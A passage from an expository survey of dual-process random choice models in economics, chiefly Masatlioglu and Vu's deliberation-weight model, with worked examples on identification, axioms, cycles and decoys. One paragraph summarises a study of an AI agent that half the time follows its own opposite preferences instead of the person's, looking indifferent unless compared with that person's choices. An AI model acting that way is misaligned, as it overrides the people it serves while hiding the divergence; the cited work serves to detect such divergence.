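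Proportionality would hold if the reasons for deliberating had nothing to do with the menu. Perhaps the regular thinks about lunch on quiet days and grabs something on busy ones, so that deliberation corrects the same fraction of mistakes on every menu. But this assumes a constant weight from the start and abandons the idea that deliberation responds to how good intuition's answer is. If deliberation does respond, the regular needs some sense of how often intuition goes wrong on each menu to keep α constant, and it is hard to see how the regular could get that without deliberating.

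Masatlioglu and Vu themselves expect the weight to vary in some settings, because people should rely more on intuition when comparing options takes more effort, as it does when there are many options or very similar ones. Their extended model has a separate α for each menu, but several rankings can then fit the same choices. A constant weight is most believable when the menus are about equally hard, as in an experiment where every question offers two similar gambles.

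### Cues, alter egos and queues

Circumstances matter in addiction. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) models a drug user who decides in one of two modes. In the hot mode, the person takes the drug regardless of their preferences. In the cold mode, they consider every option and its consequences, including how today's choice affects the chance of entering the hot mode later. Environmental cues, such as a bar where the person used to drink, trigger the hot mode.

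The probability p of the hot mode depends on the person's addiction state, which reflects their past use, and on their current activity. The state is 0 for someone who has never used the drug. Using it in a period raises the state by one step and abstaining lowers it by one, but never back to 0. In each period the person chooses between an activity that exposes them to cues, one that avoids cues, and rehabilitation, which rules out use for that period. In state 0, p is zero for every activity.

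For someone who intends to abstain, the deliberation weight is 1 − p, where p is the chance of entering the hot mode. If p is 30% at a party and 10% at home, the weight is 0.7 at the party and 0.9 at home. The person has some control over the weight because they choose in the cold mode whether to go to the party. If they plan to use the drug, both modes lead to the same action and p has no effect on what they do that evening.

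An earlier version, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel 2002), collects evidence for this picture. In 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam war relapsed much less often than other young male addicts of the period, perhaps because they met fewer of their old cues at home. The smoking figures fit people whose plans fail at unplanned moments, but they also fit people whose preferences change. The comparison with veterans is suggestive, but the two groups had become addicted in very different circumstances.

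*A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation* (Chatterjee and Krishna, 2009) models a person who chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it, unless an alter ego with different tastes makes the second choice. Chance determines whether the alter ego appears, so the person can prefer a smaller menu. Suppose a diner values salad at 10 and cake at 4, and the alter ego, who always takes the cake, appears half the time. A restaurant that serves both is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 to the diner, and one that serves only salad is worth 10.

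A person who never gives in could rank the restaurants in the same way. In a model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, the diner always orders the salad, but resisting the cake takes effort. If that effort lowers the value of the meal by 3, the restaurant with cake is again worth 7. Dekel and Lipman (2012) discuss the connection between the two accounts, which in general requires the alter ego's probability to depend on the menu. Suppose the restaurant adds doughnuts, which the diner values at 2, and resisting them lowers the value of the meal by 5. The menu is now worth 5. For an alter ego who takes the doughnut to produce the same value, it must appear with probability 5/8, so the deliberation weight falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Someone who saw only which restaurants the diner picks couldn't tell whether the weight is 0.375 or the diner is fully in control and finds it tiring, but someone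 who also saw what the diner eats could.

In Pennesi (2016), in *Deciding fast and slow*, the weight depends on how long the person has to look at the options. A fast self values option x at u(x) and a slow self values it at v(x), and the person picks the option with the highest

u(x) + φ(t) v(x)

where t is the time available and φ rises with time from zero. This weight applies to values, as in Schneider's model, but it can still make choices random, because waiting times are random. Suppose a shopper in a checkout queue has u = 3 for sugar-free gum and 1 for chocolate, v = 0 for the gum and 1 for the chocolate, and φ(t) equal to the minutes spent waiting. The shopper takes the gum in queues shorter than two minutes and the chocolate in longer ones. If 40% of queues last more than two minutes, the shopper picks chocolate 40% of the time.

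Daniel Houser and colleagues found that each extra minute in a supermarket queue raised the probability of buying a tempting snack by 0.17. Pennesi explains this by treating the slow self as the one that wants the snack. More time to think puts more weight on the slow self, but the slow self isn't always the wiser one. Cues are similarly ambiguous. In a later model, Pennesi lets a cue give more weight to a "hot" self, as when a picture of a starving child prompts a donation. Few people would call that donation a mistake in the way that Bernheim and Rangel call a relapse a mistake.

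### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

People may also deliberate when a problem looks new. *Dual Decision Processes* (Cerigioni, 2019) models a shopper who compares each decision with earlier ones. A similarity function scores each pair of situations between 0 and 1. If the score for some earlier situation passes a threshold, and the option chosen then is still available, the shopper repeats that choice automatically. Otherwise the shopper chooses the best option. The threshold, which Cerigioni calls α, is a cut-off for similarity rather than a deliberation weight, though a higher threshold means more deliberation.

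His example has ten options, numbered from best to worst, and a threshold of 0.55. The similarity of two menus is the number of options they share divided by the number that appear in either.

- The first menu offers options 3, 4, 5 and 6. There is nothing to copy, so the person deliberates and takes 3.
- The second menu adds options 1 and 2. The similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67, so the person takes 3 again and misses two better options.
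- The third menu offers options 1, 3, 4 and 7. Its similarity to the earlier menus is at most 3/7, or about 0.43, so the person deliberates and takes 1.

In the example, the person deliberates on five of the eight menus. That share depends on the order in which the menus arrive. If the first two menus swap places, the person deliberates on both and makes no mistake. They take option 1 from the larger menu and cannot copy that choice on the smaller one because option 1 is missing.

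Cerigioni assumes the threshold, while Ilut and Valchev, in *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, derive one from the cost of thinking. In their model people know their circumstances perfectly but are unsure what to do about them. Memory supplies an immediate estimate of the best action, based on what the person worked out in similar situations before. This is System 1. The person can then think harder, which produces a new but imperfect estimate, at a cost that rises with the information gained. The action is

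old estimate + weight × (new estimate − old estimate)

and the weight that makes the best trade-off is

1 − κ/σ², or zero if σ² is smaller than κ

where σ² is the person's uncertainty about the old estimate, measured as a variance, and κ is the cost of reasoning. Suppose a household's first thought is to spend €2,000 this month. If σ² is 10,000, which corresponds to a typical error of €100, and κ is 4,000, the weight is 0.6. If careful thought then suggests €2,200, the household spends €2,120. In a more familiar month σ² might be only 3,600. That is below κ, so the household spends €2,000 without further thought.

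This is an averaging weight, because it moves a single action part of the way towards a new estimate. Whether the person deliberates at all depends separately on whether σ² exceeds κ. Uncertainty is lowest near situations the person has already thought about and grows with distance from them, so the model explains why familiarity would switch deliberation off, as Cerigioni assumes.

Ilut and Valchev point to field evidence that fits this. Firms that adopt a new technology think hard about it at first, then settle into routines until something like a machine breakdown makes them reconsider. People who move home rethink how they travel. In both examples, behaviour changes when circumstances do, but moving also changes which bus routes are available, so some of the rethinking would happen without any switch between systems.

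Deliberation in this model depends on how wrong people think they might be, not how wrong they are, so someone who is confident and mistaken never checks. The mistake can last indefinitely if it keeps the person in familiar situations. Ilut and Valchev describe households that overestimate how much they should spend, so they stay close to their borrowing limit and never meet the unfamiliar situation that would make them think again. A constant α requires m to be proportional to intuition's error rate, but on such problems m is zero even though that rate is high.

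Both familiarity models also have trouble explaining why people choose differently from the same menu, which is the variation this literature sets out to explain. Cerigioni's shopper would deliberate once and then copy that choice if offered the same menu every day. In Ilut and Valchev's model, deliberation reduces uncertainty to exactly κ, so a person who returns to the same situation does not think about it again. The deliberation weight would be 1 on the first day and 0 from then on, and the answers would never change. Yet answers in the Warwick experiment differed in nearly a fifth of comparisons. Cerigioni's model leaves open which past choice a person copies when several are similar enough, which could produce some variation, but the rest would have to come from noise that neither model includes. But the same participants became more consistent without earning more on average, as we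 would expect if they were copying old answers.

### Overriding some proposals more than others

Doubt can also depend on the particular answer that comes to mind. Ilut and Valchev cite experiments by Valerie Thompson, Jamie Turner and Gordon Pennycook, who found that people were more likely to think again when their first answer came with a weaker feeling of rightness. This suggests a version of the default-interventionist account in which System 1 proposes an option by the Luce rule, and System 2 replaces it with the best option with a probability q(x) that depends on the proposal x. The person ends up with a non-best option only if System 1 proposes it and System 2 lets it through, so

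ρ(x, S) = w(x)(1 − q(x)) / w(S)

for every option except the best, which gets the remaining probability. If q is the same for every wrong proposal, this is the DST model with α = q.

The value of q for the best option doesn't affect choices, because checking a correct proposal doesn't change it. Two canteen regulars could both correct 40% of their wrong proposals, while one also checks 40% of the right ones and the other checks none of the right ones. Their choices on the full menu would be identical, but the first would deliberate on 40% of days and the second on 32%.

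Now suppose the regular overrides soup 20% of the time and pasta 60%. This could be because soup is the usual choice and feels right, or because pasta is the worse mistake and easier to catch. The Luce weights are still 5, 3 and 2 for soup, pasta and salad, and the deliberate ranking is still salad, soup, pasta.

| Menu | Soup | Pasta | Salad | Share of mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, salad | 40% | 12% | 48% | 35% |
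| Soup, pasta | 85% | 15% | – | 60% |
| Soup, salad | 57.1% | – | 42.9% | 20% |
| Pasta, salad | – | 24% | 76% | 60% |

The last column shows the α each menu would require, which ranges from 20% to 60%. Letting α vary between menus doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the odds of soup against pasta on the full menu are 10 to 3, while the DST model with the original Luce weights gives 5 to 3 whatever α is.

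Different Luce weights cannot rescue a fixed α. Write v(x) for w(x)(1 − q(x)), and suppose some DST model with weights w′ matches the table. Its odds of soup against pasta on the full menu must be right, so we can scale the new weights to make w′(soup) = v(soup) and w′(pasta) = v(pasta). Matching the three pairs then requires

(1 − α)(w(soup) + w(salad)) = v(soup) + w′(salad)

(1 − α)(w(pasta) + w(salad)) = v(pasta) + w′(salad)

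(1 − α)(w(soup) + w(pasta)) = v(soup) + v(pasta)

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third gives (1 − α) w(soup) = v(soup), so α = q(soup). The same steps with soup and pasta swapped give α = q(pasta). A fixed weight can therefore reproduce the choices only if the regular overrides soup and pasta equally often.

If a feeling of rightness governs whether deliberation overrides intuition, the override rate is unlikely to be the same for every option. Familiar options have large Luce weights and probably feel right, so the wrong options that intuition proposes most often would also be the ones that deliberation is least likely to correct.

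## Recovering the weight from observed choices

A researcher has to infer the deliberation weight from what people choose. Suppose the researcher knows how often the canteen regular picks each dish from each menu, but not the regular's ranking, Luce weights or deliberation weight. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that if the DST model is right, only one combination of these three fits the choices, and that menus of two and three options are enough to find it.

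### Finding the ranking

A pair of dishes on its own does not reveal which one the regular ranks higher. If the regular picks soup over pasta 60% of the time, deliberation might favour soup, or it might favour pasta while intuition leans heavily towards soup. The ranking shows up in how the odds between two options change when a third joins them. For any options x, y and z, let

D(xy,z) = ρ(x,{x,y,z}) / ρ(y,{x,y,z}) − ρ(x,{x,y}) / ρ(y,{x,y})

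Under the Luce rule, adding z to the menu leaves the odds of x against y unchanged. In the DST model, adding z always raises or lowers those odds, depending on the ranking.

If x is the best option on a menu S, its odds against y are

w(x)/w(y) + [α/(1−α)] × w(S)/w(y)

where w(S) is again the sum of the Luce weights on the menu. Adding an option increases w(S), so the odds of the best option always rise. Deliberation gives x the same number of percentage points however long the menu is, while y has to share the intuitive choices with more rivals.

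The odds of the second-best option against the worst move the other way when the best one joins the menu, as the earlier comparison of menus with and without salad showed. Here are all three changes for the canteen regular:

| Odds | Dish added | Before | After | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad against soup | Pasta | 1.33 | 1.73 | +0.40 |
| Soup against pasta | Salad | 3.44 | 1.67 | −1.78 |
| Pasta against salad | Soup | 0.56 | 0.35 | −0.22 |

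Adding pasta to the menu raises the probability of choosing salad relative to soup, and adding soup raises the probability of choosing salad relative to pasta, so salad is the best dish. Adding salad lowers the probability of choosing soup relative to pasta, so soup is second. The same reasoning works for any three options, and each pattern of increases and decreases gives one ranking.

| D(xy,z) | D(yz,x) | D(zx,y) | Ranking, best first |
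|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | − | x, y, z |
| + | + | − | x, z, y |
| − | + | + | y, x, z |
| − | + | − | y, z, x |
| − | − | + | z, x, y |
| + | − | + | z, y, x |

The model rules out three pluses or three minuses, because in either case no option would gain on both of the others, so none would be best. With more than three options, the researcher ranks every triple this way and checks that the rankings are consistent with one another.

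### Finding the weights

With salad on the menu, the regular eats soup or pasta only on intuitive days. Together they make up 48% of lunches, and pasta's 18% is three eighths of that. Intuition alone would therefore choose pasta over soup 37.5% of the time. When the salad runs out, the regular actually chooses pasta over soup only 22.5% of the time, because deliberation now always picks soup. Dividing 22.5 by 37.5 gives 0.6, so intuition decides on 60% of days and α is 0.4. For a menu T = {x, y, z} with x ranked first, y second and z third, the formula is

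α = 1 − ρ(z,{y,z}) × [ρ(y,T) + ρ(z,T)] / ρ(z,T)

The Luce weights come from pairs that include the worst option. Only intuition ever picks the worst option z, so its probability against y is (1 − α) × w(z)/(w(y) + w(z)), and rearranging gives

w(y)/w(z) = (1 − α)/ρ(z,{y,z}) − 1

For soup against pasta this is 0.6/0.225 − 1, or 5/3. For salad against pasta it is 0.6/0.36 − 1, or 2/3. These ratios match the example's original weights of 5 for soup, 3 for pasta and 2 for salad. The researcher can now predict the regular's choices from any larger menu of dishes that have appeared in the smaller ones.

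### The least popular option can be the best

Masatlioglu and Vu apply the method to a person choosing among four options, x, y, z and t. The person picks x 2/5 of the time from any pair that includes it. In the other pairs, the person picks y over z, y over t and z over t, each 3/5 of the time. From {x, y, z} and from {x, z, t}, the person picks x 11/35 of the time and each of the other two options 12/35 of the time. Option x is the least popular on every one of these menus that includes it.

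Adding z raises the odds of x against y from 2/3 to 11/12. Adding x lowers the odds of y against z from 3/2 to 1, and adding y lowers the odds of z against x from 3/2 to 12/11. The signs are plus, minus, minus, so the ranking is x, y, z. The other triple gives x, z, t in the same way, which puts x first among all four. The deliberation weight is

α = 1 − (2/5) × (24/35) / (12/35) = 1/5

and the Luce weights are 1/10 for x and 3/10 for each of the others. The person deliberates a fifth of the time and then always takes x, but intuition favours each of the other options three to one. The table shows what happens to x as the menu grows.

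| Options on the menu | x by deliberation | x by intuition | x in total | Each other option (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 11.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| 4 | 20% | 8% | 28% | 24% |

When all four options are available, the model predicts that the person will choose x 7/25 of the time and each of the others 6/25. So x is the most popular option on the full menu, though it is the least popular on every smaller menu.

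Someone who judged the options by how often the person chose them would rank x last, and might see no harm in withdrawing it. If the DST model is right, withdrawing x would remove the option the person considers best. The prediction for the four-option menu is a test of the model, because under the Luce rule an option that is less popular than another on one menu is less popular on every menu that has both. Passing this test would confirm the choice formula but would not show that x is better for the person. The same probabilities could come from someone who follows a list of recommendations a fifth of the time, and the list might be bad.

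Choice frequencies can mislead even without a second system. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that choosing one option more than half the time reveals a preference only if we assume something about the shape of the noise. If x is worth 1 more than y to someone on 60% of occasions and 4 less on the other 40%, they will choose x more often, although y is worth 1 more on average. Because the noise can't be observed directly, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer propose using response times. People tend to decide faster when the options differ more in value, so the choices of y should be quick. They prove that if choices of the less popular option are comparatively slow, the popular option is at least as good, whatever the shape of the noise.

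In Masatlioglu and Vu's example, this rule gives the opposite answer to the DST model. When the person chooses between x and y, half of the choices of x come from deliberation and all the choices of y come from intuition. If deliberation takes longer, choices of x are slower on average, and the rule implies that y is at least as good as x. Under the rule, a slow choice is a sign of a near tie, but in the DST model it is a sign of careful thought, so a researcher has to know why a choice was slow before using its speed to rank the options.

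### Five conditions on the choices

The formulas give a value for α even when the model is wrong. Masatlioglu and Vu therefore list five conditions, or axioms, that choice probabilities satisfy if and only if they come from a DST model:

1. Positivity: the person sometimes chooses each option on every menu.
2. Rationality: the rankings of the separate triples combine into one ranking of all the options.
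3. Strict Regularity: adding an option lowers the probability of every option already on the menu.
4. Constant Proportional Gain: apart from the best option, what one option gains when another disappears is proportional to how often the person chose the one that disappeared.
5. An unnamed condition on the worst remaining option: its gains from the removal of each option in turn add up to exactly 1.

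Constant Proportional Gain is the condition that carries the deliberation weight. Write S∖y for the menu S without y, and define the gain to x as

A(x, y, S) = [ρ(x, S∖y) − ρ(x, S)] / ρ(x, S∖y)

The gain is the increase in x's probability as a share of its new probability. When soup runs out on the full canteen menu, the regular's probability of choosing pasta rises from 18% to 36%, a gain of 0.5. Dividing by soup's original 30% gives about 1.67. If pasta runs out instead, soup rises from 30% to 42.9%, a gain of about 0.3, and dividing by pasta's original 18% gives about 1.67 again.

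The two ratios agree because the regular chooses both dishes only by intuition while salad is available. Soup accounts for half of the regular's intuitive lunches, so when it disappears, the intuitive lunches that used to go to soup make up half of the new total for pasta. In general the gain equals w(y)/w(S), the share of intuitive choices that went to y. The observed probability ρ(y, S) is smaller than this share by a factor of 1 − α, because deliberation never chooses y. Hence

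A(x, y, S) = ρ(y, S) / (1 − α)

and the constant is 1/(1 − α), which is 1/0.6 for the regular. For a Luce chooser, who never deliberates, the constant is 1. At α = 0.9 it is 10. The best option has to stay out of this comparison because part of its probability comes from deliberation.

The constant gives the researcher more ways to estimate α. With three dishes there are three estimates: one from removing soup, one from removing pasta, and one from the earlier formula, which uses the menu without salad. For the regular, all three are 0.4. The fifth condition ensures that they agree. On the canteen menu, it requires three gains to sum to 1: pasta's gain when salad is removed (0.2), pasta's gain when soup is removed (0.5), and soup's gain when pasta is removed (0.3). If Constant Proportional Gain holds, this sum is 1 only when the earlier formula gives the same α as the other two estimates.

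The sum also depends on using the right ranking. If the researcher wrongly took the order to be pasta, soup, salad, the three gains would add up to about 0.89. Under the Luce rule, however, the sum is 1 for every order. Masatlioglu and Vu also prove the converse, which gives a new characterisation of the rule. If a random choice function has positive probabilities and its gains sum to 1 for every order, it must be a Luce rule.

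Three dishes give five independent probabilities, two from the full menu and one from each pair. The DST model fits them with three parameters, α and two ratios of Luce weights. This leaves two testable restrictions, and requiring the three estimates of α to be equal accounts for both.

The regular from the previous section, who overrides soup 20% of the time and pasta 60%, would not meet these requirements. Removing soup gives an estimate of 0.2, removing pasta gives 0.6, and the formula gives 0.35. The DST model fails, but each removal estimate still gives the override rate of the removed dish.

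Masatlioglu and Vu prove the theorem by building a DST model from choices that satisfy the axioms. The fourth and fifth conditions give a single constant for all menus. That constant and the pairs that include the worst option determine the Luce weights. They show that the DST formula holds for pairs and extend it to larger menus one option at a time, using the axioms, which link the probabilities on each menu to those on the menus with one option fewer. The signs behind the ranking imply that the constant is greater than 1, which puts α between 0 and 1. Strict Regularity guarantees that the best option has a positive Luce weight.

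### When the weight varies between menus

All of this assumes that α is the same on every menu, and there are good reasons to doubt that. If each menu can have its own α, with three options the model fits any positive choice probabilities that violate IIA.

Masatlioglu and Vu give an example in which a person picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each 3/4 of the time, and picks each option 1/3 of the time when all three are available. No fixed deliberation weight fits these choices, because all three D values are −2. With a separate deliberation weight for each menu, three different rankings fit them. In each ranking, the top option has a Luce weight of 1/9 and the other two have 4/9 each.

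| Ranking | α for {x, y} | α for {y, z} | α for {x, z} | α for {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 11/16 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| y, z, x | 1/16 | 11/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| z, x, y | 1/2 | 1/16 | 11/16 | 1/4 |

For any two options, at least one of these rankings puts the first ahead and at least one puts the second ahead, so we cannot tell from the choices which one the person prefers.

Knowing the ranking would not solve the problem, because on any menu with salad, a stronger intuitive pull towards salad can produce the same choices with less deliberation. If salad's Luce weight were 5 instead of 2, the regular's choices would be the same with a deliberation weight of 0.22 on the full menu, 0.14 for soup and salad, and 0.04 for pasta and salad. Only the soup-and-pasta menu would still need a deliberation weight of 0.40. The deliberation weight α is the same on all four menus only if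 salad's Luce weight is 2. Without assuming a constant α, the researcher cannot tell how many of the regular's salad choices came from deliberation.

Masatlioglu and Vu offer two partial remedies. If the two systems are aligned, the more popular of two options on any menu is always the better one, so the ranking follows directly from choice frequencies. This assumption rules out cases like the example in which the best option is unpopular. Alternatively, the researcher may know the best option from other evidence. For example, economists might disagree about how to rank two specialist journals but agree that *Econometrica* is better than both. The specialist journal whose odds improve more when *Econometrica* is removed from the menu is then the better one. This recovers the ranking, but in general not the deliberation weights or the Luce weights.

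### When the choices come from many people

The method still works on choices pooled across people who differ only in how often they deliberate, and the result is their average α. If their intuitions also differ, the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a second customer has the regular's ranking and also deliberates 40% of the time, but has Luce weights of 1 for soup, 9 for pasta and 30 for salad. Pooling equal numbers of lunches from the two customers gives an estimate of 0.24 from the formula, 0.57 from removing soup and 0.47 from removing pasta, although the correct value for both customers is 0.40.

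The disagreement shows that one DST chooser could not have made all these choices. If we allow several, each with their own ranking, Luce weights and α, the model makes almost no predictions beyond those of random utility in general, such as regularity. Masatlioglu and Vu show that mixtures of DST choosers can come arbitrarily close to any random utility model, because every random utility model is a mixture of fixed rankings and a DST chooser with α close to 1 behaves almost exactly like someone who always follows a fixed ranking. The same applies to one person whose ranking or intuition changes with their mood.

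A researcher generally cannot recover the mixture of rankings from the choices either. Suppose half of a canteen's customers rank soup, pasta, salad, bread, and the other half rank pasta, soup, bread, salad. If everyone swaps their last two dishes, the share of customers choosing each dish stays the same on every menu. The order of salad and bread matters only when soup and pasta are both missing, and half the customers prefer each before and after the swap. The researcher therefore cannot tell from the choices whether the people who prefer soup to pasta also prefer salad to bread.

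Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that choices do not, in general, reveal the distribution of preferences behind them. Lin (2026) explains in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that restricting people's preferences can solve this problem. If the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility, the choices do reveal the distribution. Lin proves that they still do if people also differ in how much they dislike disappointment. But under weighted expected utility, another modest extension of expected utility, the result holds for lotteries over three prizes and fails for four or more. Following each person separately is a more direct way to recover the deliberation weight than restricting preferences.

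### When deliberation is noisy too

The recovery method also assumes that deliberation is free of error. If it is not, a second Luce rule could replace the fixed ranking. With three options, the model would then have five unknowns and only five independent probabilities, leaving none to test it. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) finds that menus of two and three options are still enough to recover two Luce rules, except for a negligible set of parameter values. The amount of data needed is a bigger problem. According to *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020), pairs and triples are enough when each rule decides half the time, but its own method for unequal shares needs larger menus and many more observations.

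Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, uses two Luce rules to describe an AI agent that chooses on a person's behalf. The agent follows the person's preferences with probability α and its own otherwise. A researcher who observes both the person's choices and the agent's can recover α and both sets of preferences if the choices differ. If they are identical, the agent may be fully obedient or may share the person's preferences. In one example, the agent follows the person half the time and otherwise follows preferences that rank the three options in the opposite order. It picks each option equally often, so it looks indifferent unless its choices are compared with the person's. If the researcher sees only the agent's choices, recovery generally requires at least four options, and the researcher still cannot tell which preferences belong to whom, so the weight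 could be α or 1 − α, as in the general mixture formula. The DST model avoids this ambiguity because a fixed ranking and a Luce rule behave differently.

### How many choices it takes

A researcher must estimate choice probabilities from a limited number of choices, and the method depends on small differences between ratios. With 100 choices from each menu, the estimate of D(xy,z) in the four-option example would have the wrong sign roughly one time in six. The researcher would then get the wrong ranking or a pattern that the model rules out.

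Estimates of α are imprecise even when the ranking is known. With 100 lunches from the full canteen menu and 100 from the soup-and-pasta menu, the formula's standard error is about 0.16, so if the true value is 0.40, estimates of 0.25 and 0.55 are both within one standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 1,000 lunches from each menu.

Luce recognised the difficulty when he first proposed his rule, estimating that it would take thousands of observations to compare the odds between two options with and without a third on the menu. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) recount this in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, and show that any test of IIA that works in the worst case needs a number of observations that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the total size of the menus tested. With 20 options, the sizes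 of all the possible menus add up to about 10.5 million, while those of the pairs and triples add up to 3,800. The square roots are about 3,200 and 62. Masatlioglu and Vu's reliance on small menus is therefore an advantage, although the result gives only a minimum and the best available test may need far more.

Ten options make 165 menus of two or three, so 100 observations of each menu would take 16,500 choices from one person. Participants in the longer Warwick experiment made 864 each. When Masatlioglu and Vu estimate the model from real data, they fit all the menus at once by maximum likelihood, which makes better use of limited data. They recommend fixing a plausible ranking in advance to save computation. They suggest that one guide to the ranking is how often people pick each option, which would have put x last in their own example.

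## Choice patterns the mixture predicts and how well it fits

The DST model adds a ranking and one number, α, to the Luce rule. Masatlioglu and Vu show that these additions let it produce three patterns that the Luce rule forbids and that economists have long wanted a model to explain. They also fit the model to five datasets of real choices.

### A cycle from two orderly processes

Every Luce rule and every fixed ranking satisfies both weak stochastic transitivity and a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. Under the stricter condition, someone who chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time each must choose x over z at least as often as they make either of those choices. The canteen regular violates this condition by choosing salad over soup 57.1% of the time and soup over pasta 77.5% of the time, but salad over pasta only 64% of the time.

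Masatlioglu and Vu show that the weak condition can also fail. In their example, a person ranks x first, y second and z third, and α is 1/4. The Luce weights are 1/6 for x, 1/3 for y and 1/2 for z, so intuition ranks them in the opposite order.

| Choice | From deliberation | From intuition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| y over z | 1/4 | 3/10 | 11/20 |
| x over z | 1/4 | 3/16 | 7/16 |

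The person picks x over y half the time and y over z slightly more than half the time, but picks z over x most of the time.

Deliberation adds the same 25 percentage points to the better option in every pair, however far apart the two options are. Intuition's lean towards the worse option gets stronger with distance. Rearranging the DST formula for a pair shows that a person picks the better option at least half the time exactly when

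w(better) / w(worse) ≥ 1 − 2α

The threshold here is 1/2. The weight ratio is 1/2 for x and y, and 2/3 for y and z, so both pairs meet the threshold. The ratio for x and z is the product of these two, 1/3, so that pair does not.

The cycle can run in only one direction. If the ratios for both neighbouring pairs were below the threshold, their product would be lower still, so the person would follow the intuitive ranking throughout. A DST chooser who produces a cycle therefore follows the deliberate ranking between neighbours and reverses it between the extremes. Cycles disappear once α reaches 1/2, because the threshold is then zero. With aligned systems, no cycles occur at any α, since every ratio is above 1, and Masatlioglu and Vu show that even the strict condition then holds.

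Violations of weak stochastic transitivity appear in repeated choices between gambles. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, reanalysed two experiments and found that the average participant violated the condition in 20.6% of the possible cycles in one and 15.4% in the other. With only a few repetitions of each choice, some violations can occur by chance, so these figures overstate how often the underlying probabilities are circular. The most common cycles had the shape the DST model allows. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much bigger prize. This would follow if deliberation favoured the safer gamble and intuition the larger prize.

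Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose instead that some people's preferences really are circular. Noise matters most in close calls, which tend to be slow, so cycles caused by noise should contain some slow choices. Yet in 54% of the violations in one experiment and 90% in the other, every choice in the cycle was fast. In a two-system model, speed could instead reflect which process decided. But with a constant α, every pair has the same mix of intuitive and deliberate choices, so the DST model does not explain why cycles would be concentrated among the fast pairs.

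### Buses and cheap copies

In Debreu's problem, a traveller who splits trips evenly between a car and a red bus should not use the car much less when a blue bus becomes available. Masatlioglu and Vu replace the car with a train. They relax the model slightly to let the traveller rank the two buses equally, below the train, with ties split evenly in deliberation. The buses have the same Luce weight.

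For the traveller to split trips evenly between the train and one bus, the train's Luce weight must be exactly 1 − 2α times the bus's, the threshold from the cycle example, with α below 1/2. When all three are available, the train's share is

α + (1 − α)(1 − 2α)/(3 − 2α) = 1/(3 − 2α)

At α = 0 this is one third, as under the Luce rule. It rises to 40% at α = 0.25 and 45.5% at α = 0.4, and approaches one half as α approaches 1/2. This result does not require the traveller to prefer the train. If the buses tie for first and the train is last, the same steps give (1 − α)/(3 − 4α), or 42.9% at α = 0.4.

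The numbers come out right, but the calculation does not use similarity. A bicycle that the traveller ranked level with the red bus, with the same Luce weight, would take as many trips from the train as the blue bus does. Debreu argued that the blue bus should take fewer than the bicycle. The model also needs odd parameters to keep the train's share near one half. If the train is the favourite, intuition must almost never choose it, while deliberation chooses it on nearly half of all trips.

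The mixture does better on a related puzzle about crowded markets. Masatlioglu and Vu cite a result by the economists Patrick Bajari and Lanier Benkard that, in almost all popular models of discrete choice, a product's market share falls to zero as the number of products grows. A superior product could therefore lose nearly all its customers if enough poor ones were added. In the DST model, the best product's share never drops below α. Suppose the canteen adds copies of its pasta, the dish the regular ranks last. The table compares the regular, whose α is 0.4, with a Luce chooser who has the same shares on the original menu.

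| Copies of pasta added | Salad's share, DST | Salad's share, Luce rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 43% | 18.6% |
| 100 | 40.4% | 2.7% |

This floor depends on α staying at 0.4 as the menu grows. If α falls towards zero as products are added, so does the floor. A constant α is most plausible when the added products are easy to dismiss, as 100 identical plates of pasta would be.

The protection also applies only to the top-ranked product. Suppose the canteen instead adds a dish that the regular ranks just above salad, with the same Luce weight of 2. Deliberation now always picks the new dish, which gets a 50% share. Salad's share falls from 52% to 10%, while soup's falls only from 30% to 25% and pasta's from 18% to 15%. A dish ranked only slightly above the favourite therefore takes the whole of α, and 42 of the 50 percentage points it gains come from the old favourite. This prediction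 is sharper than the floor and easier to test.

### Decoys

The DST model obeys regularity, so it cannot produce the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy raises the target's share. Letting α vary between menus would allow the effect, but as the recovery problem showed, a model that flexible fits almost anything.

In another approach, Masatlioglu and Vu suppose that some options on the menu may be out of stock or unnoticed, and that the researcher cannot see which. The person applies the DST rule to the remaining options and takes nothing if none remain. This model of availability comes from Brady and Rehbeck, who give each set of options a fixed base probability and rescale these probabilities over the sets that the menu allows.

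A made-up example shows how regularity can then fail. A shopper ranks the rival first, the target second and the decoy last. The Luce weights are 2 for the target and 1 each for the others, and α is 0.4.

| What the shopper notices | Decoy not offered | Decoy offered | Chance of choosing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 30% | 15% | 100% |
| Target and rival | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Target and decoy | – | 30% | 80% |
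| All three | – | 10% | 30% |
| No target | 40% | 30% | 0% |

Without the decoy, the shopper picks the target 30 + 0.4 × 30 = 42% of the time. With the decoy, the share rises to 15 + 6 + 24 + 3 = 48%. The target gains because the shopper often notices it together with the decoy and overlooks the rival.

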